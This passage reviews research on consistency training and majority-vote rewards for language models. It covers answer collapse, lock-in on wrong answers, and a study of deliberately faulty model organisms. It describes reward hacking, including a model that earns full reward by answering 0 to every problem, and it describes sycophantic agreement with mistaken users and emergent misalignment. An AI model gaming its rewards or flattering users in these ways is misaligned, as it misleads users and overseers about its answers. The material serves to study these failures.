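Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, dropped kappa because it is sensitive to how common each answer is, and reported observed agreement instead. A collapsed model can score perfectly on agreement, so they also reported F1, a measure of correctness that combines precision (how many of the model's "yes" answers are right) and recall (how many of the true "yes" cases it finds).

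In their training method, the model answers each question under every available prompt. If it gives the same answer under more than half of the prompts, training treats that answer as correct for all of them. Questions without a majority answer contribute nothing to the loss. Another loss term identifies the prompts under which the model is most confident in the majority answer and pulls the others toward the average of that group.

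Suppose three prompts give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Swarm distillation pulls all three toward their average, 0.6. Flip-Flop Consistency takes "yes" as the label and, if it keeps only the two prompts that give "yes" the highest probability, pulls the third toward 0.85. The third prompt no longer lowers the target, but the majority answer may still be wrong.

Hejabi and colleagues tested the method on the same 11 datasets with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Average agreement rose by 11.6 points and F1 by 8.9. Swarm distillation on the same model raised F1 by 1.4 points and slightly lowered agreement. Nearly all the improvement came from training on the majority answer, which alone raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4. On a Llama model of similar size, the full method raised agreement by 14.2 points and F1 by 8.0.

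The results for WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show why agreement should be reported with a measure of correctness. Training raised the Qwen model's agreement across prompts from 85.0% to 87.0% but lowered its F1 from 11.5% to 10.0%. A majority answer existed for 99.6% of the validation questions, but the F1 of those majority answers was 1.2%. The model almost never identified a positive case correctly, and it gave the same wrong answers across prompts.

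F1 would have been less informative if the collapsed MedGemma had leaned toward "yes" instead of "no". On a balanced set, a model that always answers "yes" has 50% precision and 100% recall, so its F1 for the "yes" class is 67%, well above its 50% accuracy. A model that always answers "no" has the same accuracy but an F1 of zero. Averaging the F1 of both classes removes this asymmetry, since either constant answer then scores 33%.

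Hejabi and colleagues also looked for collapse inside the network. On RTE, training reduced the average distance between internal states for examples with the same correct answer from 0.022 to 0.018. The distance between the two classes grew from 0.028 to 0.032, so the model had not merged the classes.

Both this check and F1 require knowing the correct answers. Hejabi and colleagues call the method unsupervised because the training loss uses no labels, but they chose checkpoints by F1 on a labelled validation set and set several hyperparameters separately for each dataset. The results therefore do not show how well the method avoids collapse when a developer has no labels.

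### A partial collapse onto the letter D

The simplest label-free check is to count how often the model gives each answer. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used this check in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, which compares BCT, RMCT and two methods that match internal states. They discarded any checkpoint that gave the same letter on at least 95% of clean validation prompts.

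RMCT rewards a model for giving the cued letter equally often with and without the cue, so a model that always gives the same answer satisfies it perfectly. Gemma-2-2B was prone to this collapse when trained with RMCT. Gupta and colleagues tried seven learning rates, and the 95% rule excluded the five highest, including the middle of the three rates used in the original RMCT work. But the original work had the model reason before answering, while Gupta and colleagues had it reply with a single letter, so the collapse may not occur when the model reasons first.

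The retained RMCT model was far below the 95% threshold, but its answers were still lopsided. Averaged over three training runs, it answered D on 54% of clean questions. No other method produced a Gemma model that gave any one letter on more than about a third of them. The skew did not show in accuracy, which was 45.4% before training and 45.8% after.

This preference for D made the model look resistant to cues. To measure resistance, Gupta and colleagues took questions that the model answers correctly without a cue, added a cue for a wrong letter, and counted how often the model switched to that letter. If the correct answer is A, the cue points to B, and the model switches to D, this measure counts the switch as resistance even though the model's answer is now wrong. And if the correct answer is D, the preference helps the model keep it regardless of the cue.

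To estimate the size of this effect, Gupta and colleagues built a control by taking the original model, before consistency training, and adding a fixed amount to the log-probability of each letter until its answers to clean questions had roughly the same mix of letters as the RMCT model's. This shift alone made the original model follow cues less often. Across five kinds of cue absent from training, the shifted model followed 49.2% of cues and the RMCT model followed 30.3%, so only 18.9 points of the RMCT model's improvement go beyond the letter preference. Gupta and colleagues built a similar control for BCT, using the mix of letters in the BCT model's answers.

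A stricter count treats every wrong answer as following the cue, so a switch to D no longer passes as resistance. It also leaves out questions whose correct answer is the letter the model chooses most often. Gupta and colleagues applied this count to cues placed after the answer options, where RMCT had seemed clearly better than BCT.

| Reduction in following wrong cues, Gemma-2-2B | RMCT | BCT |
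|---|---|---|
| New kinds of cue, before adjustment | 26.4 points | 12.5 points |
| New kinds of cue, beyond the letter-frequency control | 18.9 points | 16.4 points |
| Cue just after the options, original count | 54% | 40% |
| Cue just after the options, stricter count | 18% | 36% |
| Cue at the end of the prompt, original count | 38% | 18% |
| Cue at the end of the prompt, stricter count | 10% | 14% |

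RMCT's lead shrinks from 13.9 points to 2.5 on new kinds of cue and disappears for cues after the options. The apparent reduction for cues just after the options was larger in training runs where the model answered D more often. D made up 62%, 53% and 42% of the clean answers in this test across the three runs, and the reductions were 65%, 54% and 43%. A letter preference would produce this relationship, but three runs are too few to establish it.

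Gupta and colleagues planned neither adjustment in advance and label both exploratory. The adjustments also do not count against RMCT in general. In Llama-3.1-8B, where RMCT left no comparable preference for one letter, it still far outperformed BCT on new kinds of cue after the same control. A variant of RMCT with an added "anchor" reward also avoided the strong letter preference in Gemma. Under the stricter count, this variant removed 38% of cue following when the cue came just after the options and 30% when it came at the end of the prompt, compared with 18% and 10% for RMCT without the anchor.

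## Majority-vote rewards and agreement on wrong answers

A majority-vote reward compares many of a model's answers to the same version of a question, whereas paired-prompt training compares its answers to two versions. Developers use majority-vote rewards in reinforcement learning on problems that have a short final answer but no answer key, most often in mathematics and science. Much of this work follows test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025.

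### How the reward works

Training repeats these steps:

1. Sample several responses to a question, often 16.
2. Extract the final answer from each response and use the most common one as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every response with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward. Then update the model so that responses above the average become more likely and those below it less likely.
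5. Draw new samples from the updated model.

The label comes from the model being trained, so it can change as training proceeds. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and scattered other answers the remaining 25%. A group of 16 responses might contain seven with the common wrong answer, five with the correct answer and four with other answers. If responses that match the majority answer earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average reward is 7/16, or about 0.44. Subtracting that average leaves +0.56 for each response with the common wrong answer and −0.44 for every other response, including the correct ones.

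The update makes the common wrong answer more likely to win the next vote. The table follows this question and a second one that the model initially answers correctly 55% of the time. It assumes that the most likely answer wins every vote, that each round multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.5, and that training on one question does not affect the other. All the numbers are invented.

| Round | Question 1: common wrong answer | Question 1: correct answer | Question 2: correct answer | Average accuracy |
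|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |
| 5 | 86% | 8% | 90% | 49% |
| 10 | 98% | 1% | 99% | 50% |

Average accuracy improves even though the model has almost stopped giving the correct answer to the first question. The reward rises on both questions, so it can't be used to tell which one the model got worse at. Once all 16 responses agree, each reward equals the average, so the update is zero and cannot correct a wrong answer.

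The correct answer can win with only 20% of the votes if every wrong answer gets fewer. The reward therefore works better when a model's errors are scattered than when they concentrate on one plausible mistake.

### The collapse proposition

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, state this result as a proposition. Let y* be the answer to question x that the model π finds most likely. If training maximizes

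$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

with the majority-vote reward r, the probability of y* converges to 1. If y* is wrong, the model earns full reward for a wrong answer, an outcome known as reward hacking.

The proof assumes that λ, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model π_ref, is small. A large λ would stop the collapse early. If the vote always rewards the wrong answer in the example, the best policy multiplies that answer's original odds by e^(1/λ). Its probability would settle at 69% with λ = 1 and exceed 99.9% with λ = 0.1. In their experiments, Zhang, Yao and colleagues set this weight to 0.0001, which is far too small to protect a minority answer.

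They also treat training as a smooth flow without sampling noise. In practice, the most likely answer does not win every vote. With 16 samples and ties broken at random, the correct answer in the example would win about 24% of the first votes, and a few early wins could put it ahead.

Finally, the proof gives every possible answer its own adjustable score, so training on one question cannot affect another. A real network uses the same weights for all questions, so the result can be better or worse than the proposition implies, depending on how training on one question affects the others.

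### One answer for every question

In the worse case, the model gives the same answer to different questions. Zhang, Yao and colleagues warned that a model could satisfy a majority vote by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues later observed this behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B (*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, 2026).

The model was trained only on physics, chemistry and biology problems that it had solved in at least one but not all of 16 attempts, so it could sometimes solve every problem in the set. Its performance improved for a while under majority-vote training but collapsed after 500 steps.

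Rahman and colleagues show two responses from step 846. One problem asked for a sucrose solution of a given concentration in 100 grams of water. The model correctly calculated that this required 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. The other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against friction proportional to its speed. The model derived the correct formula, τ₀/k, but again gave 0 as its final answer. Both responses received full reward because every sample for each problem had the same final answer, 0.

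The model could still do the calculations, and anyone who compared its reasoning with its answer would notice the fault. The reward was based only on comparing final answers to the same question, so it did not reflect whether the model gave the same answer to unrelated questions. Counting final answers across questions would expose this collapse without labels, as it does for collapse in paired-prompt training.

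Not every model collapsed. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, improved at mathematics and science when trained with majority-vote rewards. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to how well pretraining had prepared each model for the subject.

### Early lock-in on individual questions

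A model can lock into a wrong answer on a single question without such a general collapse. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) models this as a race between the two answers most likely at the start. While their probabilities are close, chance decides which one wins each vote. Once one has a clear lead, it wins most votes and the reward widens the gap.

In the simplest version, each answer has its own score and training does not change the scores of other answers except through the votes. For a close start and small steps, the runner-up overtakes the leader with probability

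$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ζ₀ is the initial gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers, η is the step size and σ̄ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. In the example, ζ₀ is ln(0.45/0.30), or 0.41. If √η σ̄ is also 0.41, the runner-up wins 16% of the time, and if it is twice as large, 31%. As η approaches zero, so does the runner-up's chance, which gives the same outcome as the collapse proposition.

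The scores of all answers depend on the same weights, so training that lowers the score of a third answer can also lower the score of one of the two leading answers more than the other. Hwang and colleagues call this spillover, and it can make the second-place answer the more likely winner. Without a correction for spillover, the formula fitted their results only when they inflated the step size by a factor of 12 to 40.

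To test their model, they trained small LoRA adapters on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. They used 500 questions for each of three language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In most runs, they trained on one question until the language model gave one answer letter a probability of 95%. They fixed their predictions before training, by measuring how the ten scores depended on the shared weights and simulating the race 2,000 times for each run.

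Hwang and colleagues scored the predictions with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and 0.25 for always predicting 50%. Across five groups of runs, the simulation scored between 0.117 and 0.159, which was 0.057 to 0.084 better than a statistical model based on the initial probabilities, even though they had fitted that model to the outcomes. They scored only runs in which the leader's simulated chance of losing was between 1% and 99%, so easy cases did not inflate the result.

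The simulation ranked runs better than it estimated exact probabilities. Its forecasts were overconfident for the two smaller models and underconfident for Qwen2.5-7B, and Hwang and colleagues do not claim that the forecasts are calibrated. They did find that lock-in persisted in runs that continued for 300 steps, where none of the 1,792 questions that had settled on an answer later switched to another.

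For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the initial leader was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions, so accuracy can improve when the runner-up overtakes the leader. When questions were trained together in sets of 64 with shared weights, the initial leader won on 68% of them, close to the predicted 67%, compared with 83% without sharing. These experiments cover only single-letter answers without reasoning and omit the penalty for drifting from the original model. The same equations may not describe a model that writes a long solution before it answers.

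### Wrong votes that cancel across a batch

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points to a TTRL run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the model answered each of 500 competition problems 64 times, its most common answer was correct on 66.4% of them before training and 85.2% afterwards. If training had only locked in the most common initial answer to each question, this percentage could not have risen, so training on some questions must have helped with others.

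In their explanation, each training update adds together the gradients from a batch of questions. When the most common answer to a question is correct, the vote produces the same gradient as an answer key would, so only questions with a wrong majority add errors. If those errors point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, while the gradients toward correct answers share a direction and add up.

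Let ε be the share of questions with wrong labels and B the number of questions in the batch. Let ρ_g be the average cosine between the correct gradients of different questions, and ρ_e the same average for the errors. A cosine of 1 means that two gradients point the same way and 0 that they are unrelated. If errors and correct gradients have the same typical size, the formula given by Wilson and colleagues reduces to

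$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

where R is the size of the part of the update that points in a wrong direction, relative to the correct update. The table works this out for a batch in which 30% of the labels are wrong. It sets ρ_g to 0.022, the value that Wilson and colleagues measured in Qwen3-4B-Base on questions with a correct majority.

| Questions in the batch | R when errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0) | R when errors share a direction (ρ_e = 0.022) |
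|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 1,024 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

A larger batch removes unrelated errors but not shared ones. In the right-hand column, R can never fall below 0.30.

In the five models that Wilson and colleagues measured, the errors were nearly unrelated. After correcting for sampling noise, they estimated a cosine of 0.997 to 1.013 between the update from majority-vote rewards and the update from answer-key rewards, so the two point in essentially the same direction. (Sampling error can push an estimate above 1.) At practical batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it.

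They also deliberately flipped some of the correct labels. Flipping 20% at random left the direction of the update intact. When they flipped the same share by a common rule based on response length, the update's cosine with the correct one fell to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31%, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

Wilson and colleagues left out questions where the model's responses were all right or all wrong, because an answer key gives no gradient on them. This makes majority voting look better in these measurements, because it excludes the questions that the model never answers correctly, where any answer that wins the vote is wrong. For Qwen3-4B-Base, they kept 164 of 256 questions.

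Their training runs did include the full batches. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, which the model did not train on, 66 had a wrong majority at the start. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, 13 of those 66 had a correct majority, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. About 4% of the problems that had started with a correct majority lost it.

Training with an answer key still improved accuracy more than majority voting did. Across all 500 problems, the accuracy of a single response rose by 23.7 points with voting and 26.2 with the key. The accuracy of the most common answer among 64 responses rose by 2.6 points with voting and 9.9 with the key. Most of the benefit of voting therefore came from the model giving its most common answer more reliably, and a smaller part came from changes in which answer was most common.

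Wilson and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues can both be right because they studied different conditions. Hwang and colleagues returned to the same question at every step, mostly on its own, so wrong votes on that question could accumulate. Wilson and colleagues drew 256 varied questions per step and followed the model for only 20 steps. Their account depends on errors being specific to each question, and they expect it to fail when many questions share a misconception or when training keeps returning to the same questions. The second condition holds when TTRL is run on a small set of questions.

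Long runs may also weaken the cancellation. Over nine steps, the errors of different updates had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, so they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The all-zero model is an extreme case of shared error, since every vote rewards the same wrong answer and a larger batch only adds more of those votes. It collapsed after 500 steps, well past the point where Wilson and colleagues stopped.

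### Labels from a paraphrase or a slower model

Several remedies keep the majority vote but change where the label comes from. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests two such changes and their combination.

Co-rewarding-I rewrites each question and takes a separate majority vote on each version. The winning answer for one version becomes the label for the other. If a wrong answer is popular only because of a particular wording, the vote on the paraphrase can correct it. But if the model makes the same mistake on both versions, the votes agree and the mistake is rewarded. A model that always answers 0 would still receive full reward.

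Co-rewarding-II takes the label from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes more slowly. After each step, the teacher's weights become a weighted average of their old values and the current model's. If the old values had a weight of 0.99, for example, the teacher would take about 70 steps to absorb half of a lasting change in the model's weights. The teacher therefore does not immediately reinforce a brief swing toward a wrong answer, but it eventually absorbs a lasting one. Co-rewarding-III combines both changes by taking the label from a majority vote over the teacher's answers to the paraphrase.

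The table shows the results of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues for Qwen3-8B-Base on four mathematics tests, in percent.

| Source of the labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Co-rewarding-I | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Co-rewarding-II | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
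| Co-rewarding-III | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |

All three versions beat ordinary majority voting on the first three tests but fall below it on AIME 2024, the test with the lowest scores. Much of the gain on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, probably came from learning to present answers properly, since the untrained model scored far lower there than on the harder MATH500. Across models, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report an average improvement of 3.31% over other methods that reward a model without labels, and more stable training.

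A teacher that changes too slowly can lose some of the benefit of training, even though it protects better against collapse. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the frozen original model were nearly as accurate as labels from the current one but delivered much less of the correct update.

### Rewarding steady reasoning

Zhang, Yao and colleagues replace the vote with a reward called CoVo, for consistency and volatility. They split each response into steps and, after each step, measure the likelihood the model assigns to every final answer that appeared in the group. Consistency is the share of steps at which the response's own final answer is the most likely. Volatility is how late in the response another answer was still more likely.

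On MMLU, consistency averaged 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones, while volatility averaged 0.31 for correct responses and 0.82 for incorrect ones. The reward combines the two measures over all responses with the same final answer, and a separate bonus encourages varied reasoning. Because the reward does not depend on how many responses gave an answer, a correct answer with 30% of the samples could score higher than a wrong one with 45% if its reasoning were more consistent and less volatile.

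This could discourage the drift toward 0 while some responses still gave other answers. Reasoning that pointed to 68.4 grams would have low consistency with a final answer of 0, if 68.4 was among the group's answers. Once every response gives 0, there is no other answer to compare it with, and consistency is perfect by definition. A wrong answer would also score well if the model assigned it a high probability throughout its reasoning, since all the probabilities come from the model itself.

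CoVo was only slightly more accurate than TTRL. On MATH-500, it scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher across three models, or one or two problems out of 500. The main argument for CoVo is its stability. Zhang, Yao and colleagues report that its rewards stayed accurate for longer during training, while those from majority voting deteriorated.

### Finding questions at risk and adding outside information

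Another approach is to intervene before a question's majority answer becomes fixed. According to Hwang and colleagues, Lin and colleagues (2026) identified an early phase of training when a minority of samples still give the correct answer. After that phase, further training can rarely reverse a wrong majority. Lin and colleagues detect the phase during training by how often the majority answer flips. A high flip rate can indicate that the majority answer may still change, but not which answer is correct. Hwang and colleagues suggest using their own forecasts to find such questions before training, so that developers can apply their limited labels to them.

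Rahman and colleagues added outside information before reinforcement learning. They trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with full written reasoning. Majority-vote training then improved its results, whereas the standard instruction-tuned version had shown no meaningful gain. The same preparation with only the final solutions did not work. Rahman and colleagues had kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer, so this remedy also relied on correct labels, but at an earlier stage.

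## When training makes existing misbehaviour more stable

Consistency training can preserve a bad habit in the same way as a wrong answer. The model writes its own training targets, so if it cheats on tests or agrees with every user, those targets may contain the habit. In a study for the 2026 ICML conference, Africa and Mani deliberately gave models a fault, applied consistency training and measured the fault again. Cheating usually became less common, while agreement with mistaken users tended to increase.

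### Models with deliberate faults

Natural misbehaviour is hard to study because models differ in many ways at once and the right behaviour is often unclear. Africa and Mani therefore used model organisms, which are models fine-tuned to show a known fault. They made 108 organisms by combining five open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters with four faults and five random seeds, and two 70-billion-parameter models with the same faults and one seed.

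| Fault | Training that induced it | Test | Average rate before consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | About 1,000 examples of gaming the scoring of harmless tasks | 24 tasks with loopholes, such as a choice between a strict and a lenient grader | 76.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 3,000 examples of subtly risky financial advice | 56 open questions, mostly on other subjects | 18.0% |
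| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance go with positive ratings | Reviews in which they do not | 40.3% |
| Sycophancy | About 20 problems on greatest common divisors, in which the model confirms a user's correct answer | Similar problems in which the user's answer is wrong | 77.6% |

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. The sycophancy organisms' training data contained no examples of users making mistakes, but the organisms learned to confirm whatever the user proposed.

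Most runs had three phases:

1. Fine-tune a model to induce the fault.
2. Have the faulty model answer new prompts, and use a consistency method to turn its answers into labels.
3. Fine-tune the faulty model on those labels and measure the fault again.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B learned to reward hack in about 76% of tests. It then answered 500 new prompts three times each. For each prompt, the method kept the response with the highest average log-probability per token under the model, and the model trained on those 500 responses.

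That method is Self-Confidence, one of five methods that generate labels. Diverse-Decoding produces three responses with different decoding procedures, and a separate ranking model selects one. Multi-View Consistency generates a plain answer, a reasoned answer and one in a structured format, and keeps the plain answer if it agrees with at least one of the others. In Self-Refinement, the model drafts a response and then improves it. In Self-Rewarding, the model writes one response, scores it from 0 to 5 and trains on the response with the score attached.

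The other two methods, BCT and ACT, skip the labelling phase and train directly on pairs of clean and cued prompts. The BCT variant used here matches probabilities to a live target. Africa and Mani count 602 runs in total, but their tables list 80 runs each for BCT and ACT, not 80 combined, which brings the total to 682.

### Which faults shrank and which grew

The results varied so much between runs that the standard deviation often exceeded the average effect. Africa and Mani therefore rely mainly on sign consistency, the share of runs in which the fault became rarer. A share near 50% suggests no systematic effect. Runs with no change are not counted in this share, so a low share does not necessarily mean that the fault became more common in all the other runs.

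The table covers the models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Each cell gives the sign consistency and then the average change in percentage points.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | 44%, −2.8 | 45%, 0.0 | 28%, +2.2 | 12%, +4.2 |
| Diverse-Decoding | 80%, −27.7 | 38%, +0.2 | 61%, −3.9 | 42%, −1.7 |
| Multi-View Consistency | 44%, −2.0 | 74%, −1.4 | 36%, +2.5 | 20%, +4.2 |
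| Self-Refinement | 80%, −11.6 | 76%, −5.3 | 48%, +0.1 | 24%, +7.8 |
| Self-Rewarding | 40%, −1.5 | 68%, −1.9 | 60%, −2.7 | 24%, +6.0 |
| BCT | 95%, −48.5 | 95%, −17.5 | 70%, −13.2 | 35%, +10.0 |
| ACT | 100%, −55.2 | 95%, −17.2 | 30%, +9.5 | 10%, +18.8 |

BCT and ACT had the largest effects. They cut reward hacking by about 50 points and nearly eliminated emergent misalignment, which had averaged only 18% to begin with. Both also raised average sycophancy, but only ACT's increase is statistically significant after correction for the 28 combinations of method and fault. Sycophancy fell in 2 of 20 runs with ACT and 7 of 20 with BCT, and BCT's result could easily be chance. Among the label-generation methods, only Self-Confidence had a significant effect after the same correction, and it was also an increase in sycophancy.

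These tests treat every run as independent, but each method's runs come from a handful of models trained with several seeds. One unusual model can therefore contribute five similar results, and the p-values probably understate the uncertainty.

Some of the improvement under BCT and ACT may also result from damage to the models. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the models averaged 26% after BCT and 28% after ACT, compared with about 52% after the other methods. On GPQA, a science exam with four options per question, they scored 1.5% and 5%. Scores that far below chance suggest that the models often gave no usable answer, and a model that damaged may fail to exploit a loophole because it no longer can. The extent of the damage is uncertain because a breakdown by model gives much lower MMLU scores for what appear to be the same label-generation runs.

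ICML's own listing carries the title *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, which fits these mixed results better than "entrench" does.

### Choosing the response with the highest score

Africa and Mani first looked for an explanation in the way some methods select their labels. Suppose a method draws k independent responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that a response with score s shows the fault:

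$$\eta(s)=P(\text{fault}\mid \text{score}=s)$$

They prove that if η never decreases as the score rises, the selected response is at least as likely to show the fault as a random one, and drawing more candidates never lowers that probability. If η never increases with the score, the selected response is at most as likely to show the fault as a random one, and drawing more candidates never raises that probability.

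For example, suppose half of a model's responses receive a high score and half a low one. The model agrees with a mistaken user in 60% of the high-scoring responses and 40% of the low-scoring ones, so a random response agrees 50% of the time. Among three responses, the chance that at least one has a high score is 87.5%. The selected response therefore agrees with probability

$$0.875\times 0.6+0.125\times 0.4=0.575$$

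With 16 candidates, the probability is almost exactly 60%. It can't go higher, because selection only changes how often each score appears. If agreement is equally common at both scores, selection has no effect.

In the experiments, scores and faults were nearly unrelated. For one 70-billion-parameter model with Diverse-Decoding, the rate of reward hacking ranged only from 47% to 56% across groups of responses with different scores, so selecting by score could have changed the rate in the labels by at most 9 points. Yet reward hacking in the 70-billion-parameter models rose by an average of 23 points under the label-generation methods. Fine-tuning could exaggerate a small bias in the labels, but the proposition covers only the labels, not what a model learns from them.

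Reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a somewhat clearer slope, with fewer faults among the high-scoring responses. Africa and Mani connect this slope to the increase at 70 billion parameters, but their proposition predicts a decrease, which is what happened in the 8-billion-parameter model itself.

Removing selection worked about as well as keeping it. Africa and Mani varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16 in their reward-hacking tests on Llama-3.1-8B. With a single candidate, which leaves nothing to select, the reward-hacking rate fell by 17.1% with Self-Confidence, 14.6% with Diverse-Decoding and 22.0% with Self-Rewarding. With 16 candidates, the reductions were 9.8%, 9.8% and 7.3%. These appear to be relative changes from a starting rate of 22.8%, because a related test with the same starting rate lists a fall of 39%, which is too large to be in percentage points.

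These results don't show that selection does harm. Nearly all the changes are multiples of 1/41, which fits a starting count of 41 hacked responses out of 180. If so, the gap between 1 and 16 candidates is only two to six responses per method.

The proposition also fits only one of the methods exactly, Self-Confidence. Self-Refinement and Self-Rewarding, as used in the main runs, don't choose among candidates. Multi-View Consistency filters answers without ranking them, and Diverse-Decoding violates the assumption that all candidates come from the same distribution.

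### A shift in the training data

Africa and Mani propose a shift in distribution as the main cause instead. Even without any selection, the labels as a whole may differ from the responses that the model would normally give. If P is the model's normal distribution and Q is the distribution of labels, the size of the shift is

$$\Delta_{\text{dist}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

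Training a model on its own unaltered samples should not change it on average, because the samples already match its probabilities. But all five label-generation methods use decoding settings that favour more likely responses, and some also rewrite or filter the responses. Training on these outputs can change the model's behaviour regardless of which candidate is selected.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because Africa and Mani define the shift but do not measure it. They infer it from the weak relationship between scores and faults, the results with one candidate, and a test in which they replaced some labels with another model's responses. When half the labels came from the original 8-billion-parameter model, the relative reduction in reward hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0%. When half came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a stronger model, it shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. The origin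 of the labels seemed to matter more than their quality. Both starting figures were measured with no labels replaced and should be equal, so the gap of about 5 points gives some idea of the noise.

A control experiment supports the explanation for some faults but not for sycophancy. In greedy self-training, the model writes one response to each prompt, always taking the most likely next token, and trains on it without scoring or filtering. A second comparison uses an external reward model to choose among several responses. The table gives sign consistency and average change for 20 runs per cell.

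| Training | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy self-training | 70%, −7.1 | 80%, −0.8 | 40%, +1.2 | 30%, −0.7 |
| Choice by an external reward model | 65%, −6.2 | 75%, −0.5 | 40%, +1.7 | 10%, +1.5 |

Greedy self-training reduced reward hacking about as often as most of the label-generation methods did, so retraining on a model's own text may explain much of their effect. It does not explain all of the reduction under Diverse-Decoding or BCT, which lowered reward hacking by 29 and 34 points more than greedy self-training did in matched runs.

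However, average sycophancy barely changed under greedy self-training. Africa and Mani conclude that the scoring, selection or refinement in the other methods causes the increase. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their finding that the Self-Confidence score had almost no relationship with sycophancy. The control is also less clear on their main measure than on the average, since sycophancy fell in only 30% of the self-training runs, slightly less often than with BCT.

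The best comparison is probably between Multi-View Consistency and greedy self-training. According to the appendix, both take the most likely token at each step, so the main difference is that Multi-View Consistency keeps only answers that agree across formats. Sycophancy rose by 7.2 points more with this filter (p = 0.042), which fits the idea that requiring agreement keeps stable faults and discards unstable ones. But Multi-View Consistency was the only one of the five label-generation methods to differ significantly from self-training on sycophancy at the 5% level, and the difference would not be significant after correcting for all five tests.

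### Stable and brittle faults

The initial frequency of a fault cannot explain why some faults become rarer and others more common. Sycophancy and reward hacking both began at rates of just over 75%, so a process that only favoured the majority behaviour should have increased both. Africa and Mani suggest that the faults differ in stability. Agreeing with the user is a simple strategy that works in any format, whereas the reward-hacking organisms used a variety of tricks, such as guessing test cases or repeating a question to raise a word count.

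To test this, they compared the labels that 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models produced for the same prompts. The symmetric KL divergence between the two models was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise.

This is suggestive, but it measures differences between two models, not how stable one model is when its prompt changes. The narrow training could also explain some of the uniformity, because the sycophancy organisms learned from about 20 problems of a single kind.

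The pattern reversed in the two 70-billion-parameter models. Reward hacking fell in none of 10 runs, while emergent misalignment fell in all 10, by an average of 22.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models carry out reward hacking more coherently, which would make it a stable fault, but they did not test that explanation. With one seed per model, the reversal justifies repeating the experiment at scale but is not yet reliable.

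### Why earlier studies reduced sycophancy

Africa and Mani attribute the increase in sycophancy, after earlier successes with BCT and ACT, to a difference in the starting models. The earlier work began with ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were mostly free of sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues also filtered their jailbreak data for safe clean responses. The organisms were already sycophantic, so training targets based on their clean responses could be sycophantic too.

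An experiment by Gautam and colleagues supports this explanation, because it used deliberately misaligned models whose clean responses were sound. They started from inoculation prompting, in which developers fine-tune a model on harmful examples with an instruction to behave harmfully in the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). The model learns to connect the behaviour with the instruction and mostly behaves well without it. But adding the instruction back, or even a paraphrase of it, can bring the behaviour back.

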